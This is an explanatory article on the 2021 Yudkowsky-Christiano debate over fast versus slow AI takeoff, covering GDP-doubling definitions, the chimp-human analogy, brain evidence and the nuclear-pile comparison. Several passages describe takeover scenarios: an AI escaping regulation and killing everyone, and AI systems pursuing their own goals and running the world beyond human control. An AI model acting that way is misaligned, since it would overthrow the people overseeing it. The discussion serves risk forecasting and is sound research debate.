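# The chimp-human example in the 2021 Yudkowsky-Christiano debate on AI takeoff

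## The 2021 conversations and the meaning of fast and slow takeoff

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on keeping advanced AI under human control, argued in writing about whether a world-changing system would appear abruptly in a mostly ordinary world or only after years of visible, accelerating change. Yudkowsky returned many times to the example of chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains even though only humans build nuclear plants. He argued that a small change in design can evidently bring an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that the example is poor evidence about AI because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies will be trying hard to make AI useful.

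Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, as he did in 2021. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers), and that he recently joined OpenAI's board. Yudkowsky had a similar debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. Their blog posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for AI that improves itself so quickly that people cannot react.

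The 2021 exchange took place in Discord channels that MIRI had set up. It began on 5 September, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who had joined OpenAI by the time the logs came out, discussed how hard it would be to make a powerful AI safe. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to "Takeoff speeds", an essay that Christiano published in February 2018. On 14 September Yudkowsky did so live, commenting passage by passage for more than four hours. Christiano joined him late that evening, and the two argued until past midnight.

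They resumed on 20 September with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to MIRI's index of the series, their last conversation ran from 19 October to 27 November and moved from near-term predictions to the evolution of human intelligence. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the collected logs, also includes Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who discussed trend lines and economic impact with Yudkowsky, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, whose discussion with Yudkowsky closes the series. In December, Holden Karnofsky wrote a reply on a related dispute about whether the computing power of brains can be used to predict when AI will arrive.

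MIRI (2021) posted the "Takeoff speeds" discussion on 22 November, and the last logs went up on 28 February 2022. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) reported the release of the last logs and a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

MIRI left the logs almost unedited, so a single line of chat is weak evidence of what either man thought. Christiano later said he had typed one much-criticised line in about three seconds. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his points as his main argument, since what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to believe. The positions described below are therefore based on claims that they repeated or explained at length.

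### Christiano's definition

Earlier writers had defined the speed of a takeoff by how long it lasted. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that such definitions generally leave unclear what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

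Christiano defined slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within one year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts, because any year in which output doubles is also part of some four-year period in which output at least doubles. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow.

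Doubling times convert easily into growth rates. If output doubles in *T* years, average annual growth is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly the present. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says the world economy currently doubles about every 25 years. In the chat, Yudkowsky recalled growth of about 5% a year, and Christiano corrected this to 3 or 4% after a quick look at Wikipedia. So even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow about four to six times as fast as it does now for four years, and then faster still. Most of what Christiano had in mind would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

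Growth need not be steady for the test to work. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years. It has then slightly more than doubled over the four years, and if it doubles again in the fifth, takeoff was slow. Now suppose two ordinary years of 4% growth are followed by a year of 30% and a year of 100%. Output had risen only about 40% before the doubling year, so this takeoff counts as fast, although people had a full year's warning that something unusual was happening. "Fast takeoff" in Christiano's sense therefore includes scenarios much more gradual than an AI taking over the world within hours.

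Christiano had chosen a threshold that he thought would break any plausible historical precedent. A commenter objected that AI Impacts had found two cases in one long-run dataset, both around the time of the agricultural revolution, in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. Such data are shaky because they rely on guesses about ancient populations and assume that output per person hardly changed. Christiano conceded the point anyway and came to describe his threshold as something like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

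### What each man expected

Christiano's first premise, which few people would dispute, was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. His argument depends more on his second premise, that the slightly worse system would already transform the world, with economic growth and military capabilities almost as great as the better system would bring. If both premises hold, signs of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will show up in the economy well before superintelligence arrives.

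In the chat, he predicted that programmers would get "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before the end. AI would become more valuable in one industry after another, and investment would grow with it. At some point AI would double the pace of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so on his account steady improvement would turn into explosive growth. Much of the 2018 essay consists of replies to reasons for expecting a jump instead. These include the hominid example, the idea that a single missing insight might unlock general intelligence, and the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass everything before it.

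Yudkowsky was willing to grant the first premise in a sense, since with enough hindsight one can always find a precursor, and some step in the process is always continuous. He thought the second premise was plainly invalid, because an earlier system may share 95% of the later one's technology and have far less than 10% of its effect. His favourite physical comparison was the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons in a pile is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, but in a pile with nearly identical engineering and a ratio of 1.001, it grows until something stops it.

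In a gentler illustration, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though outsiders can measure it only vaguely. An increase from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while an increase from 66 to 200 in another year transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right quantity to plot will see a smooth curve, but that smoothness would have done little to help the people living through the change.

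Yudkowsky therefore expected world growth to stay at around 5% a year and then everybody to fall over dead within seconds. He thought weaker systems might be clever, but that regulation and slow adoption would keep them from raising world output much until some system no longer needed anyone's permission. He wrote that there would never be a period of 3,000% growth, which Christiano had said believers in fast takeoff expected, because by then there would be no human economy to measure.

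According to MIRI's index of the debate, Christiano held that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already essentially the technology of general AI and needed only steady scaling over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that the discovery would probably come as a surprise and lead quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world. The index, which comes from Yudkowsky's own institute, describes his view fairly but makes Christiano's too rigid. In a comment on the debate, Christiano said that AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, though he doubted that it would within five. He expected any new approach to start out worse than the old one and overtake it visibly. His case for slow takeoff could therefore hold even if a different approach replaced GPT-3 and its successors.

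World output is an awkward measure for this argument because it mixes how fast AI improves with how fast the economy adopts it. If AI improved smoothly for ten years while regulators kept it off the market, and then one system broke loose, Christiano's test would class the result as a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky found the emphasis on GDP strange, but he accepted the test on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. Given that condition, he called the absence of an earlier four-year doubling "massively overdetermined", meaning that he saw several independent reasons for it, each sufficient on its own.

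Christiano was much less sure of his side. Pressed in the comments about his confidence, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20%. Alexander, who spoke with him, reports the first figure as about one in three and remarks that Christiano is the leading gradualist only in a relative sense. The other 70% included outcomes besides slow takeoff. Christiano gave similar odds of 10 to 20% to several other odd futures, including one in which explosive growth never comes and one in which a single dominant power halts growth before any four-year doubling.

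### Why slow takeoff is neither late nor safe

Christiano used "slow takeoff" for a scenario in which AI has large effects sooner, although the word "slow" suggests that there is plenty of time. One heading in his essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The comparison assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. If takeoff is slow, the years before that date are full of upheaval as weaker AI remakes industries and armies, whereas if it is fast, those years look much like the present.

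Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He said that the date of superintelligence is itself in dispute, and that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. He was right that the two opinions tend to go together. But Christiano's definition concerns only the order of events, so it allows for a slow takeoff that begins next year or a fast one that begins in fifty years.

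The practical difference is how much warning people get. According to Alexander, a slow takeoff gives researchers time to test AI that is somewhat weaker than human, and gives governments time to notice. It also spreads control among many companies and states, so the useful preparation is learning to steer policy. In a fast takeoff, researchers have to finish the safety work beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system controls what happens. Christiano still saw danger in a slow takeoff, writing that the whole process might take only a few years and that people could easily mishandle it. When a commenter argued that slow takeoff might be worse, because safe AI systems would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use, Christiano agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier than the other.

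Yudkowsky's pessimism did not depend on speed either. He sketched a slow takeoff in which a persuasive language model talks voters into open borders and more house-building, and world output doubles in four years. He said everyone still dies in this scenario. MIRI's index describes his view of humanity's chances in 2021 as "incredibly grim".

Christiano said during the same debate that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in what AI can do, but not that AI is safe or even that its dangers will emerge gradually. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than one person against the US military. He put the risk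 for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He told Patel there was a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within twelve months.

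## Whether the step from chimps to humans shows that intelligence comes in jumps

The hominid example uses the difference between chimps and humans as evidence about how AI capability will grow. In the "Takeoff speeds" discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. No other primate drives cars, even with ten times the human accident rate, and none has built a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon. The 95% is a figure of speech, since nobody knows how to count brain technology. Still, two species can clearly have nearly all their brain parts in common and achieve very different things.

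Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Humans gained many abilities after their line split from that of chimps, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small genetic change to a chimp-like animal must be enough to produce all of them together. Evolution did not select for each ability separately. Building a nuclear plant takes nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which helped our ancestors. The people who eventually built one used brains that had evolved for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. They also needed better methods of thinking, but people could invent those without evolving new brains.

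Yudkowsky concludes that some small design changes produce very broad ability. He attributes this to a core of generality that, once complete, works across many unrelated fields at once. AI developers might find such a core too, perhaps before weaker systems have had time to change the economy.

It is hard to dispute that a small change can produce a large jump in intelligence, because humans are an example. But the example doesn't show how common such changes are, or whether AI developers are heading towards one. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that evolution didn't optimise chimps or humans for general usefulness, so progress should look at least somewhat different when people do optimise for it. He also said that GPT-3 already had a broad but shallow kind of generality. He accepted that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, leads a little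 more towards useful intermediate stages than evolution did, but he objected to people treating those stages as the default.

### The 2013 version of the argument

The example goes back to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which uses it for a different purpose, to examine what a mind gains by investing in its own improvement. Brain sizes, tools and campfires suggested to him that hominid progress was linear or mildly accelerating. He saw no sign in the fossil record that each further improvement in hominid brains took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He argued that if evolution, which has no foresight, could get steady gains from steady pressure, then a mind that redesigns itself and uses each gain to find the next should speed up dramatically.

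In that version, hominid intelligence rises fairly smoothly, and the explosion comes from the feedback. Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research until growth becomes explosive, so evidence of steady returns does little to favour one man's view over the other's. The 2021 version, in which a small change brings a whole range of abilities at once, would favour Yudkowsky if true, but a lack of diminishing returns is not enough to establish it.

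### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano had answered the example in his 2018 essay. He wrote that chimps are nearly useless because they were never selected for usefulness. A chimp's success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes might well make chimps much better at all of these. Evolution does not favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts on individuals, who gain very little from teaching the next generation, while accumulated knowledge helps mainly groups. When circumstances change, a skill that never mattered can suddenly start to matter, and then it improves fast.

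AI developers, by contrast, train for usefulness all along, so Christiano expected it to rise fairly smoothly. Features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, but he thought the features people work on usually don't.

He added that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn from the example. Suppose that intelligence in general grows smoothly, and let *p* be the probability one gives Christiano's story about selection before looking at chimps. If the story makes a human-style jump nearly certain, the probability of such a jump on the smooth view is at least about *p*. On the view that intelligence comes in jumps, it is at most 1. The likelihood ratio, which is the second probability divided by the first, therefore favours jumps by a factor of at most 1/*p*. Somebody who starts at 20% for jumps and gives the story a 50% chance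 can go no higher than 33%. If the same person gives the story only a 10% chance, the ceiling rises to 71%, and the reply is much weaker.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because Christiano had pointed out that circumstances were different for evolution and then gone back to assuming that progress would be smooth. He thought a proper explanation would give the curves that connect investment, ability and impact in human evolution, and then show how those curves change when people build AI.

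Yudkowsky was right that explaining away a counterexample to smooth progress does not show that progress is smooth. But Christiano based his case for smoothness on the history of technology, where AI Impacts had looked for sudden jumps and found few, so he only had to show that evolution is a poor guide to AI progress. Yudkowsky did not have a curve relating brain size to intelligence either. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that we can learn "very little quantitatively" about the returns on larger brains from hominid brain growth.

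Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how abrupt the step from chimps to humans was. In the 21 September log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said that anyone reasoning in Christiano's style 20,000 years ago would have seen some cute handaxes and a species that could still eat only what its niche offered. Christiano replied that by then brains had been changing very rapidly for millions of years and culture for hundreds of thousands. He said an observer of those trends would have expected something drastic within tens of thousands of years, but would not have known where it would stop. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano could have predicted this without already knowing what happened.

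### Richard Ngo's argument from culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo breaks Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimps, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. He puts the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. He chooses culture because intellectual work depends heavily on other people's knowledge, and because a primitive form of culture is easier to imagine than a primitive form of science.

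Chimps have good memories and decent social skills, but nothing close to human language, imitation or teaching. Ngo considered three explanations for this gap and gave each a rough probability of being the most important.

| Why chimps lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until other skills approach the human level | 40% | Yudkowsky |
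| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano |
| Culture is too complex for an animal without those other skills to acquire | 15% | Yudkowsky |

Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy to support the view that culture becomes useful only late. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill is passed on about ten times on average before it is lost, and at 95% about twenty times. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore double how long a skill survives. In that case the jump would come from how culture works, and breeding animals for usefulness would not remove it.

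The explanation that helps Christiano is that language needs both a speaker and a listener, so one talented chimp gains little from it, and listeners also have to worry about deception. Ngo pointed out that altruism faced similar obstacles but still got started among relatives. However, he found it quite plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimps useful cultural skills.

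According to Stout and Hecht (2017), many species reliably pass on behavioural traditions, but researchers disagree about whether any nonhuman species accumulates culture by building on what earlier generations learned. A clear case of slight accumulation would support Christiano's view, because it would show that an animal far below human level can accumulate a little culture and benefit from it.

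On the question about AI developers, Ngo recalls that the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. Much like evolution, they would then improve one thing and get surprises in another. If new ideas have more effect when more computing power is available, an idea that researchers overlook for ten years will cause a bigger jump when somebody finds it.

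If the two answers are independent, Ngo's numbers imply only a 15% chance that both halves of Christiano's reply hold. Yet Ngo reported only a small shift towards very fast takeoff. This seems logically reasonable to me, because Christiano's reply could fail even if intelligence doesn't come in jumps.

 The overlooked idea would still have to be a big one, and in the meantime people can supply whatever skills their AIs lack.

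That last point came up again in a chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo said he had found the hominid example fairly compelling until he thought about the specifics. He argued that the human jump came partly from a sharp cultural shift, which AI training will not include. He thought early humans would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from. Yudkowsky replied that AI will have peculiarities of its own. For instance, people can run more of an AI, whereas human brains can't grow on demand or merge. He guessed that since human history contained a threshold, the history of AI will contain some odd thresholds too. That guess may be sensible, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold of any particular size or at any particular time.

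In 2013, Yudkowsky had considered the cultural objection, which is that if humans pulled ahead because they crossed a threshold into sharing knowledge, AI cannot cross the same threshold again and gain as much. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed such thresholds, but he doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way over them, and he was extremely sceptical that there were no more ahead.

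A related inference rests on an analogy between AI training and evolution as a whole. Evolution built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, so training might likewise produce an inner process that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

### Brain size or brain software

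Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would change his mind about if the step from chimps to humans turned out to be mostly a matter of brain size. He said that would be a pretty different world. If evolution had just kept adding more of the same, with predictable gains, he thought intelligence would be less scary and less dangerous by default.

Yudkowsky did not think that a bigger brain alone had made humans. Human brains are about four times the size of chimp brains, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* points out that organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, the change should have taken far less than five million years. Yudkowsky thought that better brain software came first and made extra brain tissue worth the energy it used. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy,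 and a more efficient design could have let it shrink, but it grew. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky warned against treating that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

Cotra had looked in the paper and elsewhere for a calculation of how fast humans should have evolved if brain size was the main factor, but had found only qualitative statements. She suggested that intelligence may have been only modestly useful to hominids, so that weak selection took a few million years to enlarge the brain. Yudkowsky described a graph that would compare smooth returns on intelligence and brain size with the energy a brain uses, but he had no citation ready. Cotra asked again how long it should have taken and got no number, which makes it hard to say that five million years is too slow.

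Yudkowsky instead pointed to large animals. Elephants have brains several times heavier than human ones, so if adding synapses (the connections between neurons) were enough, they could have become intelligent using a much smaller share of their bodies' resources than hominids did. Large dinosaurs could have done so even earlier. Since neither did, he argued, hominids must have started with better algorithms.

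Christiano thought the difference between chimps and humans was mainly brain size or the number of neurons, especially in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Elephants need big brains to run big bodies. Birds are smart while using little energy, which shows that intelligent brains with low energy needs are possible but that evolution often fails to produce them. Brain size had also been increasing at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates, so whatever started the process was at work long before humans split from chimps. Chimps are also exceptionally smart compared with other animals, and Christiano thought it would be too much of a coincidence if the cause of their intelligence had little to do with what made humans special.

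Yudkowsky replied that faster brain growth in the smarter animals is what one would expect if intelligence depends on algorithms. The observation fits both theories. Cotra then pointed out that his evidence concerned an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, while the question was about chimps and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major innovation after the split in the same way. He had earlier said that 95% of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should have existed in the last common ancestor of humans and chimps. He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits during the hominid expansion, but less firmly.

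Christiano also conceded some points. He used "size" to include the routine algorithmic improvements that tend to accompany it. He was open to one difference as large as that between the older LSTM network and the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, if there had been about ten such differences earlier. By the end, Yudkowsky was confused about what they disagreed on.

These concessions matter for AI. If the important innovation came long before chimps, the human step looks more like scaling up an old design. Cotra asked the next day why AI's equivalent innovation should lie in the future, when it could have been neural networks in the 1960s or, in the 1980s, backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust those networks. Yudkowsky then answered other questions of hers.

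### What the neuron counts add

In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman followed up with data on animal brains. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which does a lot of fine motor control and probably helps control the trunk. In most animals the cerebellum's share is 80% or less. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, although the elephant's cortex weighs twice as much.

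Shulman gave no neuron count for chimps. He cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that in primates brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.1, and cortex mass grows in direct proportion to the number of cortical neurons. The last column below uses these relationships to estimate the counts for a chimp brain, which is a quarter the size of a human one, assuming that the cortex is smaller by the same proportion.

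| Relative to a human | Elephant | Chimp (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 3 | 0.28 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 0.33 | 0.25 |

On these figures, elephants and chimps have broadly similar numbers of cortical neurons, and humans have three or four times as many as either. This considerably weakens the elephant argument, because even with better software, elephants would have fewer cortical neurons to work with than humans do.

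Another possible explanation, besides brain size and software, is that primates can add neurons with less extra brain weight than rodents can. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has over three times as many cortical neurons as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, a large rodent. Shulman called the primate advantage a possible hardware innovation. Chimps presumably have it too, so it would explain why primates could scale up their brains, but not why humans differ from chimps.

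He also considered whether intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands. He guessed that the benefit might be 4 to 10 times smaller for an elephant. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human, and by the usual rules for how energy use grows with body mass, it should burn 12 to 16 times as much energy. A brain that uses a given amount of energy would therefore take a correspondingly smaller share of the elephant's total. On those guesses, the elephant still benefits slightly more relative to the share of energy its brain uses, so the smaller benefit alone does not explain why elephants did not become more intelligent. Shulman leaned towards the view that scale was the key, but said the available explanations were still not fully satisfying.

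Yudkowsky's other evidence was that the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. He gave no source, and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the region is unusually large for a primate brain of human size. Even if he was right, uneven growth would be weak evidence that intelligence comes in jumps. Christiano noted that brains change structure as they get bigger, and that neural networks also need small design changes as they grow.

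Christiano's own evidence from human variation is also weak. He estimated that extending the effect of brain size within humans down to a chimp-sized brain would lower ability by about four standard deviations, to an IQ of 40. He considered that roughly comparable to a chimp, with some allowance for human adaptations to culture. Yudkowsky objected that many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not just smaller ones. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the brain sizes of healthy people. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, which implies that a four-deviation drop in ability corresponds to a brain 10 to 13 standard deviations below the human average.

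Even if a fourfold increase in brain size explains most of the change from a chimp-like animal to a human, that would not be entirely reassuring, because AI developers can cover a comparable range of scale within a single generation of models. Christiano mentioned in the same conversation that GPT-3 had involved spending about 100 times as much as GPT-2.

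## Whether early general intelligence pays before it dominates

Even if AI developers find a core of generality, as Yudkowsky expects, takeoff could still be slow. Much depends on how useful the core is while it is weak. If a weak general system already makes money or speeds up research, companies will invest heavily in it, and its effects will show up years before it becomes overwhelming. But if specialised machines beat it at everything until very late, few people will pay for it before then. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in their last logged conversation, using an analogy with fast animals.

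### Why an investor would have backed cheetahs

Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a product, G, which brains manufacture. People can use G to make other things, but they need a lot of it before those things beat what specialists can do. In his example, humans were still slower than cheetahs and peregrine falcons a thousand years ago, and overtook them only when they had accumulated enough G to build cars and aircraft.

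Evolution cannot look ahead or copy a competitor's successes, so Yudkowsky imagined an investor who could do both. In his example, an investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have worked on muscles and tendons, and might have envied falcons. Early humans were not the fastest runners, so he saw no reason for the investor to copy them until very late.

Christiano had trouble working out what each part of the chimp-human analogy represented, so he and Yudkowsky went through it piece by piece. AGI means artificial general intelligence.

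| In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|
| Cheetahs | Specialised robots that already make a profit |
| An investor improving cheetahs | Companies improving those robots |
| Successive human ancestors, H(1) to H(n) | Successive general systems, AGI(1) to AGI(n) |
| H(n) builds cars | AGI(n) builds better robots than the robot companies do |
| No counterpart | An AGI replaces the people who design robots |

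H(n) is the ancestor that builds cars and then, on evolution's timescale, transforms the world before any investor in cheetahs can react. If AI followed the same course, AGI(n) would become able to build more profitable robots about an hour before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky said this was not his median estimate, but it was what had happened historically. Investment might go to the AI equivalents of cheetahs, such as factory robots, and do little for general systems beyond paying for chips that both kinds of system use.

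### Doing the work and doing the research

Christiano accepted the comparison for an AGI working as a robot, but he cared about when AGIs start replacing the people who design robots. Evolution has no equivalent stage, because early humans could not assist natural selection. He pointed out that humans are great at breeding animals, so an investor in cheetahs who could employ humans would have wanted them as breeders long before they could build a car.

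Christiano expected early AGI to be valuable in this way. He thought a mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable for accelerating R&D", mostly research on AGI itself, starting years before any system could take over. Yudkowsky asked where the huge investment would come from if general systems were not yet profitable as robots. Christiano thought they would be very profitable as robots, but that their value for research would be enough to attract the investment. An AI that replaces humans at designing robots sounded to Yudkowsky like a sign that the world was about to end or already had.

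Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much time separates an AI that is useful for research from one that can take over, and the cheetah analogy has no bearing on that. It does show that foresight alone would not guarantee early investment in general intelligence. An investor who judges technologies only by how well they perform today's tasks could easily overlook it.

Christiano also doubted that G is useless in small amounts. He thought human brains were already better than other animals' brains at nearly everything, including controlling a body, and that elephants beat unarmed humans because of their bodies. If a human brain could run an elephant's body, he expected it to defeat ordinary elephants without tools after some practice or a short period of evolution. Yudkowsky found this view strange and thought that humans beat large animals only once they had weapons, which require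 a lot of G.

Christiano needed the claim because he thought a good factory robot's brain would resemble a good researcher's, so progress on one would carry over to the other. But a modern human brain comes late in the series of ancestors, and how well it could control an elephant's body would be little evidence of what H(3) could do. Christiano admitted that he didn't know much about animal motor control and might change his mind if he learned more. If he found out that humans are not unusually good at it, the world would look more like Yudkowsky's picture to him, but that alone would not persuade him to expect a fast takeoff.

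Christiano conceded more on another point, agreeing that the winner-take-all outcome, in which one species ended up with nearly all the power, looks more like Yudkowsky's model of AI than his own. He added that humans' competitors were tens of millions of years behind. He argued that companies can copy each other much faster than species can, and can raise money and hire people in large coalitions, while a clever small team would still need a great deal of hardware to keep up. Yudkowsky replied that small software teams regularly beat big corporations between 1980 and 2000, and he blamed regulation for the change since. The concession did little to weaken Christiano's case for competition, because his reasons for expecting it do not depend on evolution.

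### When AI overtakes human researchers

The crossover point is when AI contributes to AI progress as fast as human researchers do. Christiano argued that AI takes over the work at about this point, so its pace then must be close to the pace people had already reached. His shrinking doubling times therefore start from the human pace: 1 year, 1 year, then 6 months, 3 months and so on. He could not see why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, since an AI that took a year would already have caught up with them.

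A commenter on the debate proposed a simple model in which this holds. Let *q* be the quality of AI, *h* the speed at which people improve it, and *r* the strength of AI's contribution to its own improvement:

d*q*/d*t* = *h* + *rq*

While *q* is small, people do nearly all the work and quality rises linearly, but growth becomes exponential once *q* is large. The crossover comes when *rq* equals *h*. Total progress is then 2*h*, twice what people manage alone. Christiano said his claim was true in this model, although he expected growth to be faster than exponential after the crossover. In his series, the doublings take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. These times add up to one year, so unless something slows growth down, every later doubling fits into the year after the crossover.

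The argument assumes that people let AI help as soon as it can. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. He was counting the actual gain in output after the usual bottlenecks, so a tool that doubled programming speed would not count as doubling output if everything else stayed slow.

Yudkowsky doubted that "as fast as humans" meant anything definite, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of output for a fixed budget. Cotra framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to foom without human help. She said the answer for current systems might be "never". She took Yudkowsky to expect the answer to change from never to a fairly short time, and Christiano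 to expect it to change to a very long time and then shrink year by year. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

Christiano saw the same pattern in human history. He said culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, and he thought it odd to predict that culture would become infinitely fast before overtaking evolution. Yudkowsky replied that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution. He suggested that the equivalent for AI was perhaps a month between being mediocre at improving itself and being great at it. Both could be right, because culture could have overtaken evolution at a modest speed and then accelerated sharply. Christiano's argument limits the speed at the crossover, but the acceleration afterwards depends on how much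 each improvement helps with the next.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's main answer was his comparison with a nuclear pile. The pile's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. One starting neutron leads to *k* neutrons after one generation, *k*² after two, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total over all generations is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons in each generation doubles every ln 2/ln *k* generations, and the total grows without limit.

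| Multiplication factor | What one starting neutron leads to, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 neutrons in total |
| 0.99 | 100 in total |
| 0.999 | 1,000 in total |
| 1.001 | Doubling about every 693 generations |
| 1.01 | Doubling about every 70 generations |

At *k* = 1.001 the number of neutrons grows about a thousandfold in 6,900 generations and a millionfold in 13,900. Yudkowsky was right that a smooth cause can produce a change of regime. But anyone who measures the total or its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, can see *k* approaching 1. The total rises tenfold from each of the first three rows to the next, and the reciprocal shrinks steadily towards zero.

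How sudden the change looks also depends on how long a generation lasts. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) gives the number of neutrons after time *t* as *N*₀e^((*k*−1)*t*/τ), where τ is the average time from a neutron's release to its absorption. In a reactor that slows its neutrons down, τ is about a thousandth of a second. The number of neutrons would then double every 0.7 seconds if *k* were 1.001, and grow 22,000-fold in one second if *k* were 1.01.

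The first real pile was much slower. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Enrico Fermi's team raised the factor to 1.0006. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes and had increased 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. If each generation of neutrons had lasted a thousandth of a second, each doubling would have taken little more than a second. But a small share of neutrons emerge some time after the atom splits, and these delayed neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. Fermi knew in advance that if he raised the factor by another 0.65%, the reaction could grow without the delayed neutrons, and therefore far faster.

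For AI, a generation would be one round in which a system helps to produce a better one. If each round multiplied ability by 1.001, ability would double in about a month with hour-long rounds and in 58 years with month-long rounds. Larger gains per round would shorten both times. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because an AI can inspect its own code, run copies of itself and think much faster than people. If each round needs a long training run and many experiments, the same regime change could take years.

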